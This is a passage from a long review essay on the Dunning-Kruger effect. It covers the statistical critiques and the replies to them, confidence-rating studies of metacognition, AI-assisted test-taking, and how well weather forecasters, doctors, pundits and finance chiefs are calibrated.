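Krueger and Mueller argued in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect were together enough to explain the pattern, without differences in metacognitive skill. (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the 1999 paper.) They found the pattern in their own data, but none of the measures of metacognitive skill they tried could account for it. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, the lowest scorers' errors were no longer larger than the highest scorers'.

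In *Unskilled and unaware—but why?*, published the same year, Kruger and Dunning replied that Krueger and Mueller had used unreliable tests and unsuitable measures of metacognitive skill. On an unreliable test, luck produces much of the pattern, so correcting for luck will remove much of it. That result is weak evidence about better tests. Kruger and Dunning applied the same kind of correction to their 1999 data and found that it could not explain the low scorers' overestimation.

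They also pointed to their experiments, in which students lowered their estimates after ten minutes of logic training. Regression to the mean cannot explain that change. This is a good argument against the view that the overestimation is only luck, but a weaker one against a shallow slope that everyone shares, because Krueger and Mueller's model does not explain why the slope is shallow. It may be shallow because people lack knowledge that training can supply, which is the shared-information reading.

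If everyone uses the same line, changing the average self-placement should change who makes the largest errors. In the table, the slope stays at 0.2 and only the average varies.

| Average self-placement | Error at the 12th percentile | Error at the 87th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | +46 | −14 |
| 50 | +30 | −30 |
| 34 | +14 | −46 |

Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it* (2006), using twelve tasks across three studies. People tend to rank themselves lower relative to others when a task feels hard, as Moore and Healy's students did on the hard quizzes. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers differed very little in how accurately they ranked themselves. On harder tasks, the best performers were less accurate than the worst. Burson and colleagues concluded that people at all skill levels make similar errors. In their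 noise-plus-bias model, everyone has an imprecise idea of their own standing, and the difficulty of the task pushes everyone's estimate up or down.

These results rule out the claim that the least skilled always misplace themselves the most. They are weaker evidence against the dual-burden account, because placement also depends on what people believe about others. A strong performer who finds a task hard may know her own score and still wrongly assume that others did better. Kruger and Dunning had already explained that the top quarter misplaced themselves because they misjudged other people. Still, the results show that the size of a group's placement error is a poor measure of its self-knowledge, since making the task harder can reverse the ranking of groups by error.

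### The ends of the scale

Someone at the bottom of a scale can misjudge their score only by overestimating it. On the 1999 card problems, the bottom quarter solved almost none, so nearly any mistake about their score had to be an overestimate. Krajc and Ortmann made the same point about ranks in *Are the unskilled really that unaware?* (2008). Students in the bottom quarter who misplace themselves can only choose a higher quarter, and those in the top quarter can only choose a lower one.

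Krajc and Ortmann also argued that weak students at a selective university have a harder time judging their rank than strong students do. Such a university admits people from the upper end of the ability range, where there are many good students and few brilliant ones. Most of its students are therefore crowded near the bottom of the university's own range, where someone who slightly misjudges their ability can badly misjudge their rank.

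The effect can be large. Suppose students' talent, measured in points above the admission standard, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so that there are fewer students at each higher level. A student at the 12th percentile is only 1.3 points above the standard. If she overrates her talent by 5 points, she places herself at the 47th percentile, 35 points too high. A student at the 87th percentile who makes the same 5-point mistake places himself at the 92nd. Both students are equally good at judging their talent, but their errors in rank differ by a factor of seven.

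This argument depends on the assumed distribution of talent, and it applies only to ranks. Students in the bottom quarter of the 1999 grammar test also overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, which crowding near the bottom of the class cannot explain. The limits of the scale cannot easily explain it either, because these students averaged 9.2 out of 20 and had plenty of room to underestimate their scores.

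Magnus and Peresetsky nevertheless argue that the ends of the scale alone explain the pattern. They studied 665 students in Moscow who predicted their grades, out of 100, on a statistics exam after answering the first part but before seeing the second. Anyone whose prediction was within three points of the grade received a bonus point, and 97% took part. On average, the students predicted 38.6 points and scored 39.8, so as a group they were not overconfident.

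Magnus and Peresetsky fitted a model in which each student privately expects their actual grade plus random noise. On average, these expectations rise point for point with actual grades, so the model contains no general insensitivity to skill. The Dunning-Kruger pattern comes from students whose private expectation falls outside the grading scale. Since nobody predicts exactly 0 or 100, the model assigns these students a random prediction somewhat inside the nearest limit.

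Magnus and Peresetsky estimated the amount of noise in two ways. One was to choose the values that made the students' individual predictions most probable, which gave a standard deviation of 12.7 points. With this much noise, a student who scores 10 has about a 22% chance of privately expecting a score below zero. Moving those expectations back onto the scale raises the average prediction for such a student from 10 to between 15 and 16. For a student who scores 40, close to the class average, the limits of the scale make almost no difference.

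When they instead chose the values that best reproduced the average prediction at each grade, the fit was nearly perfect, but the noise rose to 29.6. That is hard to reconcile with the data, in which the differences between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of only about 13 points. The limits of the scale probably contribute to the pattern near its ends, but the close fit does not show that they produce all of it. The model also treats the grade as fixed and the prediction as noisy. But the students made their predictions before seeing half of the exam, so some of the luck must have been in the grades.

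### Looking for a bend or a wider scatter

All these explanations assume that people at every skill level have the same basic ability to judge themselves. If low performers had less insight, self-estimates plotted against skill should depart from a single straight line with equal noise around it. Low performers' estimates might be more widely scattered, or follow skill less closely than those of high performers.

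Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for both signs in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*. They asked 929 members of the general public to rate their own intelligence, gave them an intelligence test, and fitted a line predicting self-ratings from test scores. They used the Glejser test to check whether people's distances from the line shrank as scores rose, and added a squared term to the equation to check whether the line bent. Neither test supported the Dunning-Kruger hypothesis, although the usual comparison of four groups produced the familiar pattern. They concluded that people misjudged their intelligence to the same degree across the whole range.

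The result depends on how Gignac and Zajenkowski measured the self-ratings. Participants marked one of 25 columns, labelled in groups of five from "very low" to "very high", and Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the columns to IQ points in equal steps. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) argues that this conversion probably produced the finding of equal errors. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so a conversion based on that curve would probably have been more appropriate.

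The two conversions can give very different results. If the middle column stands for an IQ of 100 and each column is worth five points, someone who marks column 18 claims an IQ of 125. But if that person thinks of the columns as 25 equal slices of the population, column 18 means roughly the 70th percentile, which is an IQ of 108. The second conversion compresses the middle of the scale and stretches the ends, which can make a straight-line relationship curved or an even scatter uneven. The tests check for curvature and uneven scatter, so the finding of equal errors is only as convincing as the conversion.

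The two tests can detect uneven insight, but even with a perfect scale they could miss one form of the dual-burden account, a bias that grows steadily as skill falls. If people overrate themselves a little more for each step down in skill, the fitted line becomes flatter but stays straight, and the scatter around it need not change. This would look exactly like a shallow slope that everyone shares.

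Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied similar models to data from a British study that had followed people from birth, and came to the opposite conclusion. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, rather than using a single test. They measured self-assessment with questions at ages 10 and 16 about school performance and being clever. They found the Dunning-Kruger effect, which they define as a closer relationship between self-assessed and actual ability at higher levels of ability. Men tended to overestimate themselves relative to women, but the effect was not specific to either gender.

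Combining many tests greatly reduces the role of luck. If a single test had a reliability of only 0.5, the average of 18 comparable tests would have a reliability of about 0.95. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as bad luck on a test. But Hiller's warning applies here too, because answers to a question about how clever one is can be ranked but have no natural spacing. Children also learn how well they are doing at school from marks and teachers, so these self-assessments measure something different from a person's sense of how a test has just gone. The two studies disagree, and neither settles whether less skilled people have less insight.

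### Sorting people by what they expected

Dawson and de Meza (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, which *Psychological Review* accepted on 30 May. They propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability. Acting on a high opinion of oneself is risky, but less so for capable people, who make fewer disastrous mistakes. Capable people also gain more from being thought capable. Other people can therefore take self-belief as evidence of ability, even when everyone exaggerates. If so, the most able people have the most reason to be overconfident, and Dawson and de Meza report that they are.

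Dawson and de Meza describe their analysis in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), an article for general readers. People cannot predict their luck, so someone with an unusually low score will often have expected a better one. Sorting people by expected score instead of actual score removes this bias, because good and bad luck should balance out among people with the same expectations. Dawson and de Meza extended this idea to treat randomness in scores and predictions equally. In data from a replication with several thousand participants, people with high expectations scored better than others and were also more overconfident. A University of Bath press release presents this as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger claim.

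Dawson and de Meza reverse a claim that is partly the popular version of Kruger and Dunning's. They summarise the 1999 paper as saying that the least competent people tend to be the most confident, but its claim was about errors in self-assessment. On the paper's logical reasoning test, for instance, people in the top quarter rated their own results slightly higher than people in the bottom quarter did.

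Sorting people by their expectations also creates a bias. People's guesses contain random errors, so those with the highest expectations include many who happened to guess too high. In the earlier example, the average self-placement was 66 and the slope was 0.2. Suppose self-placements have a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 29 for actual ranks. People who place themselves at 86 then have an average rank of 58, so they overrate themselves by an average of 28 points. People who place themselves at 46 have an average rank of 42 and overrate themselves by only 4. People with high expectations are therefore both more skilled and more overconfident on average, even though overconfidence falls as skill rises in the same data.

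This is why Dawson and de Meza had to allow for randomness in the predictions as well. Any such correction needs an assumption about how much of the variation in each measure is noise, and the result can depend on that assumption. Suppose that scores on a test have a standard deviation of 3 questions, estimates have a standard deviation of 4, and the two correlate at 0.5. If the noise is equally large in both, people's estimates rise by 1.7 questions for every additional question of real skill, and the most able people are the most overconfident. But this implies that only 38% of the variation in scores reflects skill. If the test's reliability is 0.8, estimates rise by only 0.83 questions, and the least able people are the most overconfident.

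Equal noise is therefore a strong assumption. Scores vary with luck, but estimates also vary because some people are more optimistic than others at every level of skill. A correction that treats these lasting differences as random error has to assume a lot of random error, and a long, reliable test may contain much less. Researchers can check how much it contains by measuring the test's reliability.

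The 2017 study of economics students required no assumption about the amount of noise in the predictions, because it compared students at different levels of skill, and random errors in their predictions average out within each level. Like the 2026 study, it corrected for luck in the scores, but the less skilled students were still more overconfident. Both studies may be right about their own data. But correcting for luck does not by itself reverse the Dunning-Kruger pattern, so the reversal in 2026 must depend on the participants, the test or how Dawson and de Meza treated errors in the predictions.

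## Tests of whether poor performers have poorer self-knowledge

One score and one self-estimate per person cannot show whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones, because the same graph appears if self-estimates rise only slightly with scores at every level of skill. A fair test needs two things that the 1999 studies lacked. Researchers have to measure skill on different questions from the ones people judge, because otherwise bad luck on a question could make someone look both unskilled and overconfident. They also have to ask for confidence after every answer, and collect enough answers to compare people's confidence when they are right with their confidence when they are wrong.

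### Ninety puzzles with a confidence rating for each

McIntosh and colleagues ran a test of this kind at the University of Edinburgh in 2022. It was a Registered Report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. The 151 participants, all students or graduates, solved puzzles that each showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. They chose which of two shapes completed the grid. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds, and participants had to choose even if they were guessing.

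The first 48 puzzles measured skill. Participants then solved another 90 and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain). At the end, they estimated how they would rank among 100 Edinburgh students and how they had scored on the 90 puzzles, from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (perfect).

The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared again. Skill on the first 48 puzzles correlated at −0.57 with the error in people's estimated rank and at −0.43 with the error in their estimated score. Double-dipping cannot explain these correlations, because skill and error were measured on separate sets of puzzles. As a group, though, participants underestimated their scores, guessing 62.4 on average when the true average was 77.5. Strong performers underestimated their scores by more than weak performers overestimated theirs. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that people were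 still thinking of the first 48 puzzles, which they had found harder.

McIntosh and colleagues calculated three more measures from the confidence ratings: meta-d′, metacognitive efficiency (the ratio of meta-d′ to d′) and each person's general level of confidence. For the last, they averaged each person's mean rating for right answers with their mean rating for wrong answers, so that people did not seem more confident merely because they were right more often. The table shows how each measure correlated with d′ on the 90 puzzles.

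| Measure | Correlation with d′ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| General level of confidence | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

The meta-d′ result fits the shared-information reading of the dual-burden account. Weak performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they also had less information to use. Meta-d′ was about as high as d′ across the range of performance, so people seem to have used nearly all the information they had.

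The shared-skill reading predicts that efficiency rises with skill, and it did not. With 90 answers per person, slightly fewer than Rahnev recommends, noise could have hidden a relationship, but only a weak one. If the true correlation were 0.3, and the measures of efficiency and skill had reliabilities of only 0.2 and 0.75, the observed correlation would be 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.75), or about 0.12, which is still above the interval in the table. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.1 would shrink to 0.04 and could easily go unnoticed.

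Another possible problem is that efficiency has d′ in its denominator, so a lucky run of answers raises d′ and lowers efficiency, which pushes their correlation below zero. McIntosh and colleagues also compared efficiency with skill on the first 48 puzzles, where this cannot happen, and found nearly the same correlation, −0.12. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against the shared-skill reading, at least for this kind of puzzle.

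### Were the weak performers modest enough?

Poor performers were less confident than good ones. When people were wrong, their average confidence was below 2.5 at every level of skill. When they were right, good performers were much more confident than poor ones. This result mainly contradicts the popular version of the dual-burden account, in which poor performers are more confident than others, because the account itself does not strictly require that.

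A defender of the account could reply that the poorest performers were still too confident. They did barely better than guessing, so their ratings should have been close to 1, but they averaged about 2.3. McIntosh and colleagues answer that the best performers gave their own wrong answers about the same rating, and suggest that people avoid the bottom of the scale because they think it means being sure the answer is wrong. On this view, people give a rating of about 2.3 when a puzzle is too hard for them.

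That is plausible, but the steps on the scale do not correspond to probabilities, so nobody knows whether a participant who chose 2 felt 50% or 70% sure. The study therefore cannot show whether poor performers were well calibrated.

### Does poorer insight cause the overestimation?

Even if weak performers have less insight, that may not be why they overestimate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues tested this with path analysis, which they used to split the correlation between skill and overestimation into parts that ran through other measured variables. One part ran through performance on the 90 puzzles, and the others ran through meta-d′, efficiency and general confidence. Each part is calculated by multiplying how strongly skill predicts the variable by how strongly that variable predicts overestimation when the other variables are held constant.

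According to the dual-burden account, skill improves insight and insight reduces overestimation, so the routes through insight should be negative. For people's estimated rank, the total relationship was −0.54, with −0.69 through performance and +0.15 through the three routes based on confidence ratings combined. Among people who performed equally well, those better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones placed themselves slightly higher. The results for estimated scores were less clear. None of the four routes was individually statistically significant in the full model, although a simplified model gave −0.45 through performance and +0.15 through meta-d′.

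McIntosh and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with their pointing and memory tasks. Poor performers had less insight on these tasks too, but in the path analysis this contributed little to their overestimation. The title of the 2022 paper calls its results an "empirical refutation" of the dual-burden account.

The path analysis is weaker evidence than this suggests. Overestimation is the estimate minus the performance, so a strong path through performance shows only that people's estimates rise less than their results do, not why.

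The analysis could also miss the effect of poor insight. People who cannot tell how they did will probably guess a typical figure, which raises the estimates of those who did badly and lowers the estimates of those who did well. These two effects would partly cancel out in an analysis that tests for a single effect of insight on everyone's estimates. It would be better to test whether the estimates of people with less insight follow their scores less closely.

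### A model of people estimating their own scores

Jansen and colleagues built this possibility into a mathematical model in 2021. They treated people as naive statisticians who start with a belief about their own ability and revise it based on how they think the test went. People in the model are rational in the sense that they combine the initial belief and the new evidence correctly, even if the initial belief is wrong.

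The chance of answering a question correctly depends on a person's ability θ, the question's difficulty β and the chance g of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 with five options:

P(right) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

People do not know for certain which of their answers are right. In the model, their impression of an answer is mistaken with a probability ε:

P(seems right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

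With ε at 0.4, someone who gets 30% of the questions right will have the impression of getting 46% right (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), and someone who gets 90% right will have the impression of getting 58% right. A 60-point gap in performance becomes a 12-point gap in impressions. When impressions are this unreliable, it makes sense for people to stay close to their initial beliefs, so weak performers overestimate their scores and strong performers underestimate theirs.

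Simulations with this model produced the Dunning-Kruger pattern even when everyone had the same ε. A mild version appeared when ε was zero, because people still gave some weight to their beliefs from before the test. Like the critics' simulations, these results show that the pattern can arise even if weak performers don't have less insight. Researchers can also use the model to test whether a larger ε for weak performers fits the data better. If their ε is larger, the line relating estimates to scores should be flatter at the bottom than at the top.

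Detecting such a bend requires many people with very low or very high scores. Jansen and colleagues repeated the 1999 grammar and logic tests with about 4,000 people per test, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. After excluding people who had failed checks or rushed, they analysed 3,515 and 3,543 responses. They then compared a version of the model in which everyone had the same ε with one in which ε fell steadily as scores rose.

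| Test | Best fit if everyone has the same ε | Best fit if ε varies with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.40 | 0.45 at a score of 0, falling to 0.35 at 20 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.45 | 0.50 at a score of 0, falling to 0.35 at 20 |

The version with varying ε fitted both tests better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. On the logic test, the best-fitting value for the very lowest scorers was 0.5, which means their impressions of whether their answers were right were no better than chance.

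This is evidence that weak performers have less insight, but it does not favour the shared-skill reading, because people who know less about logic will misjudge more of their answers even if they make full use of what they know. We cannot tell from the values of ε whether people lacked information or used it poorly. Jansen and colleagues' results therefore do not contradict the finding from the Edinburgh puzzles that weak performers have lower meta-d′ but similar efficiency.

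The evidence is also indirect, because Jansen and colleagues had only each person's overall estimate and inferred ε from the shape of a curve. They found that changing how firmly people hold their initial beliefs has similar effects to changing ε, so weak performers might be bad at judging their answers or slow to change their minds about their ability. Luck could also flatten the bottom of the curve, even if everyone had the same insight. Guessing on every question gives an average score of 4 out of 20, so the difference between people who score 2 and people who score 5 is mostly luck, and their estimates should hardly differ. Measuring skill on separate questions would have reduced this problem.

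### Dunning's reply to his critics

Dunning cited this study in 2022, in a reply to McIntosh and Della Sala in the magazine *The Psychologist*, arguing that the better-fitting model contained exactly the assumption he and Kruger had proposed in 1999. McIntosh and Della Sala replied that the assumption did improve the fit but explained only a small part of the pattern, at the far ends of the range. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarters, as in the famous graph, the two versions of the model looked the same.

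The published figures support McIntosh and Della Sala on the size of the difference. The version with equal insight accounts for about 7.7% of the variation in people's grammar estimates and 4.0% of the variation in their logic estimates. Letting insight vary raises this to 8.7% and 5.5%. Under either version, most of the variation in estimates is unrelated to people's scores. The difference was so small that, in simulations run before the study, even samples of 4,000 people favoured the version with varying insight only 82% to 85% of the time, so Kruger and Dunning's much smaller samples could not have revealed it.

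Dunning also cited evidence that does not depend on fitting curves, including the medical students who failed a resuscitation test, mostly without realising it. Regression to the mean does not obviously explain so many misjudgements, but the example does not show that the weaker students had less insight than the others. If all 95 students had assumed that they had passed, the 59 who did pass would have been right without having any more insight. To compare the two groups' insight, one would also need to know how well the students who passed could tell a good performance from a bad one.

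Dunning also cited a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists. This group knew the least. McIntosh and Della Sala objected that such a finding is circular if the knowledge test includes the same myths that the group believes. They made a similar complaint about a study in which the people who were worst at recognising false news were the most willing to share it, comparing this to discovering that the slowest runners rarely win races.

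Finally, Dunning argued that the misjudgements matter whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology course, those who received a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average. This is a fair point, but the cause determines what a supervisor should do. If weak students lack insight that strong students have, only the weak students' estimates need special care, but if everyone's estimates are poor, the supervisor should not rely on any of them.

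By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. McIntosh and Della Sala expected that the poorest performers would often be the worst at telling their successes from their failures, but they denied that this makes people overconfident.

### Covid questions and English tests

McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, tested that distinction outside the laboratory. Journalists and some researchers had explained opposition to vaccines by saying that sceptics know little and overrate their knowledge. In January 2022, 537 British adults answered 30 true-or-false questions about viruses and probability, such as whether antibiotics can kill viruses, and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. They also answered questions about their attitudes to the pandemic.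 The researchers kept disputed claims about Covid out of the knowledge test to avoid the circularity of the autism survey.

People who knew less were less confident. General confidence, calculated as in the Edinburgh puzzle study, correlated at 0.26 with knowledge. It rose from about 2.0 at the lowest score (28% correct) to about 2.7 at the highest (97%). Knowledgeable people were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the least knowledgeable gave similarly low confidence ratings to their right and wrong answers. More sceptical people knew somewhat less on average and were also slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.12).

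The least knowledgeable participants in the study may still have been overconfident. A rating of 2 meant "a little confident", but the lowest scorers did worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. The study also provides little evidence about committed opponents of vaccination, because only 21 of the 537 participants leaned towards scepticism overall. It cannot test the shared-skill reading because its questions did not meet the requirements for calculating meta-d′.

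The same paper describes a 2021 survey in which Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about Covid. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their overall knowledge at about 7 out of 10. By that measure, the lowest scorers were the most overconfident. But when people rated their certainty about each answer, the lowest scorers were considerably less certain than the top scorers.

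One explanation is that people use different evidence for the two judgements. *The future of metacognition research* describes a proposed hierarchy in which confidence in single answers feeds into the estimate for a whole test, which feeds into beliefs about one's general ability. Those general beliefs may also influence the lower levels. A visitor who doubted many of her answers could still rate her knowledge at 7 because she thinks of herself as well informed, in which case the rating would reflect her self-image more than her memory of the quiz.

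Not all studies of single answers have found poor performers to be modest. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) asked 383 undergraduates to judge each of their answers on a 20-question English test, and presented the results in a poster, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, at a psychology convention in Barcelona. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which the researchers regard as support for the dual-burden account. The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the effect was or whether good performers were also highly confident in their mistakes.

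The difference between the studies may come from the tasks. Someone who cannot see the pattern in a grid of shapes usually knows they are guessing, while someone who trusts a wrong grammar rule thinks they are right. McIntosh and colleagues (2022) allow for such confident mistakes but consider them unusual. Kruger and Dunning's account was about tasks that invite these mistakes, so results from puzzles may underestimate how often it holds for grammar or logic. Giving the same people both kinds of task would test this.

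Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, also report support for the account, but they asked about whole exam scores rather than single answers. After a real exam, 653 students in the United Arab Emirates estimated their scores out of 100 and rated how confident they were that the estimate was accurate. The bottom quarter scored 47 on average and estimated 71, while the top quarter scored 89 and estimated 86. Students whose estimates were further off were less confident in them if they were in the top quarter, but more confident if they were in the bottom quarter. The researchers conclude that low performers do not realise their estimates are wrong.

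A simpler explanation is that students generally feel surer of high estimates. In every quarter, those who gave higher estimates were more confident in them. If two students both score 47 and estimate 60 and 85, the one who estimates 85 would be more confident but further off. If two students both score 89 and estimate 75 and 88, the one who estimates 88 would be more confident and closer to the truth. This tendency would therefore produce opposite results in the two groups even if they had equal insight. The bottom quarter was also less confident in its estimates overall, with an average rating of 3.2 out of 5, against 3.9 in the top quarter.

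### When an AI system helps with the answers

All these studies assume that people answer from their own knowledge, which is no longer true when they work with a language model. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logical problems from the American law school admission test with the help of AI. A second study had 452 participants. According to Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, people in the first study scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Low scorers usually overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, but here that difference became smaller or disappeared.

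Koch suggests that people judge how well they did by how good the finished work looks, and that AI makes almost everyone's work look good. He cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which answers were right. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Fernandes argues that current AI tools do not help people learn about their mistakes and that new ones should encourage reflection.

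With AI, people can submit correct answers that they could neither have found nor checked themselves. A high scorer may know little logic and have copied good answers, and a low scorer may be capable but have accepted bad ones, so sorting people by score no longer sorts them by skill. The lack of a difference between low and high scorers therefore does not show that less skilled people judged their AI-assisted work as well as more skilled people did. To test that, researchers would need to measure each person's skill without AI first, then ask how confident they are in each answer they give with its help.

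## What experts get wrong about their own accuracy

Researchers have compared experts' confidence with their results in many professions, and found some experts almost perfectly calibrated and others badly overconfident. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need skill to judge their own work, but that doesn't mean skill is enough. People often treat it as enough, as when a patient takes a doctor's certainty as a sign that the diagnosis is right, or a company plans around its finance chief's forecast.

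### Confidence that changes less than accuracy

Researchers usually show calibration as a curve. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, explain how to draw one. The researcher collects many answers, each with a stated probability of being right, groups them by that probability, and plots the share of right answers in each group against it. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If a person gets only 70% of her "80% sure" answers right, her curve runs below the diagonal at that point, and she is overconfident there. If she gets 95% of them right, the curve runs above the diagonal, and she is underconfident.

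Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew such curves for general-knowledge questions with two options. People were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two correlated at 0.91, so people could tell hard tests from easy ones, but they adjusted their confidence too little.

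A straight line between the ends of those ranges gives a rough estimate of the effect. On a test where people get half the questions right, their average confidence would be 68%, or 18 points too high. It would be 81% on a test where they get 80% right, which is almost exactly calibrated, and 85% where they get 90% right, or five points too low.

People tend to overestimate their accuracy on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which weak students overestimate their scores and strong students underestimate theirs, is similar because the same test is hard for a weak student and easy for a strong one. An expert can therefore be overconfident or underconfident, depending on how hard the task is for her. To find out whether expertise itself improves calibration, researchers have to compare experts and novices on questions that are equally hard for each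 group.

The format of the questions makes part of the hard-easy effect unavoidable. People cannot sensibly be less than 50% sure of the option they chose out of two, so a group that gets 43% right will look overconfident. Luck could also contribute if researchers sort questions by the same answers they use to measure calibration. To check this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took questions from an earlier, more varied test and gave a hard set to 48 new people and an easy set to 45 others. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

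They also tested whether expertise improves calibration when questions are equally difficult. Experts may have thought more about their field, and so know better where their knowledge ends. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. They were no better calibrated on the psychology questions. This is a weak test of expertise, since someone who misses a quarter of the questions on her own subject may have limited expertise. But because the scores were equal, it does separate knowing which of one's answers to trust from knowing more answers.

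### Weather forecasters, doctors, pundits and finance chiefs

Weather forecasters are among the best experts at judging their own accuracy. The US Weather Bureau collected rain and snow forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period just ahead, the stated probabilities differed from how often it rained or snowed by an average of 3 percentage points. For the most distant of three periods, the difference was 5 points.

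Earlier forecasters had done worse. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 forecasts and overstated the chance of rain over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the better results of 1967–68 partly to the experience with probabilities that forecasters had gained by then. He also pointed out that the later forecasts came from daily work, while some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

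Doctors often misjudge their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure of their competence. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 found little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and 7 found a positive relationship. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately.

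Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) are slightly more positive in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*. They conclude that doctors' self-assessments predict their performance only weakly to moderately, and that doctors who misjudge themselves are usually too confident.

Eva and Regehr have argued that doctors rarely need to rate their general competence in practice, and that noticing when a particular case is beyond them matters more. In one of their experiments, people who were allowed to skip test questions tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. Doctors might therefore distinguish usefully between cases they can and cannot handle, even if their overall self-ratings are inaccurate. Medical studies often cannot measure calibration, because they ask doctors whether they are "somewhat" or "very" confident instead of asking for a probability.

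In the *BMJ* column *When I use a word . . . . Too much healthcare*, Aronson (2022) finds it comforting that qualified experts assess themselves better than novices do. But doctors' self-ratings could be more accurate than novices' and still be poor. The difference could also reflect the hard-easy effect, because experts usually find the same questions easier.

Political experts have done worse still. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Over about two decades, they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, many of them about whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. Simple statistical rules predicted the outcomes better than the experts did, and specialists on a topic were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. The worst forecasts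 came from people with extreme views who explained everything with one big idea, when they made long-term predictions in their own specialty. Tetlock argues that such people can use their knowledge to build a convincing story for what they already expect.

Finance chiefs are at least as overconfident. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed more than 13,300 of these executives' forecasts of stock market returns, made over ten years. Executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the outcomes. In uncertain times, executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst. This resembles the hard-easy effect, in which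 confidence falls too little as a task gets harder.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because they all concern the same stock market over the same ten years, and one crash could make many of them wrong at once. Finance chiefs are also not employed to predict the stock market. But CEPR's *Managers are miscalibrated*, a summary of the research for a network of economists, reports that the executives' ranges were also too narrow for their own firms' projects.

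### Comparing ranges with ranges

Rain forecasts and the finance chiefs' ranges are not directly comparable. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people were far more overconfident when giving a range than when choosing between two answers. But Murphy and Winkler also asked weather forecasters to give ranges for the next day's high temperature. The table compares those ranges with the finance chiefs' and with others that McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) review in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*.

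| Who gave the ranges | What they estimated | Stated confidence | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Next day's high temperature | 75% | 73% and 79% in two experiments |
| Auditors | Account balances | 98% | 93% |
| Currency experts | Exchange rates | 90% | 40–56% |
| Advertising, petroleum and money managers | Values in their own field | 90% or 95% | 40–60% |
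| Finance chiefs | Stock market returns | 80% | 36% |

The forecasters' good calibration therefore does not depend on the yes-or-no format. The auditors were also well calibrated, but the researchers had trained them in probability and let them revise their answers, so their calibration may have had little to do with accounting.

The table does not show whether experts are better calibrated than novices on the same questions. Experts predicted exchange rates more accurately than a group of well-informed amateurs but were no better calibrated, since the two groups' ranges contained the true value about equally often.

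### Better estimates with the same hit rate

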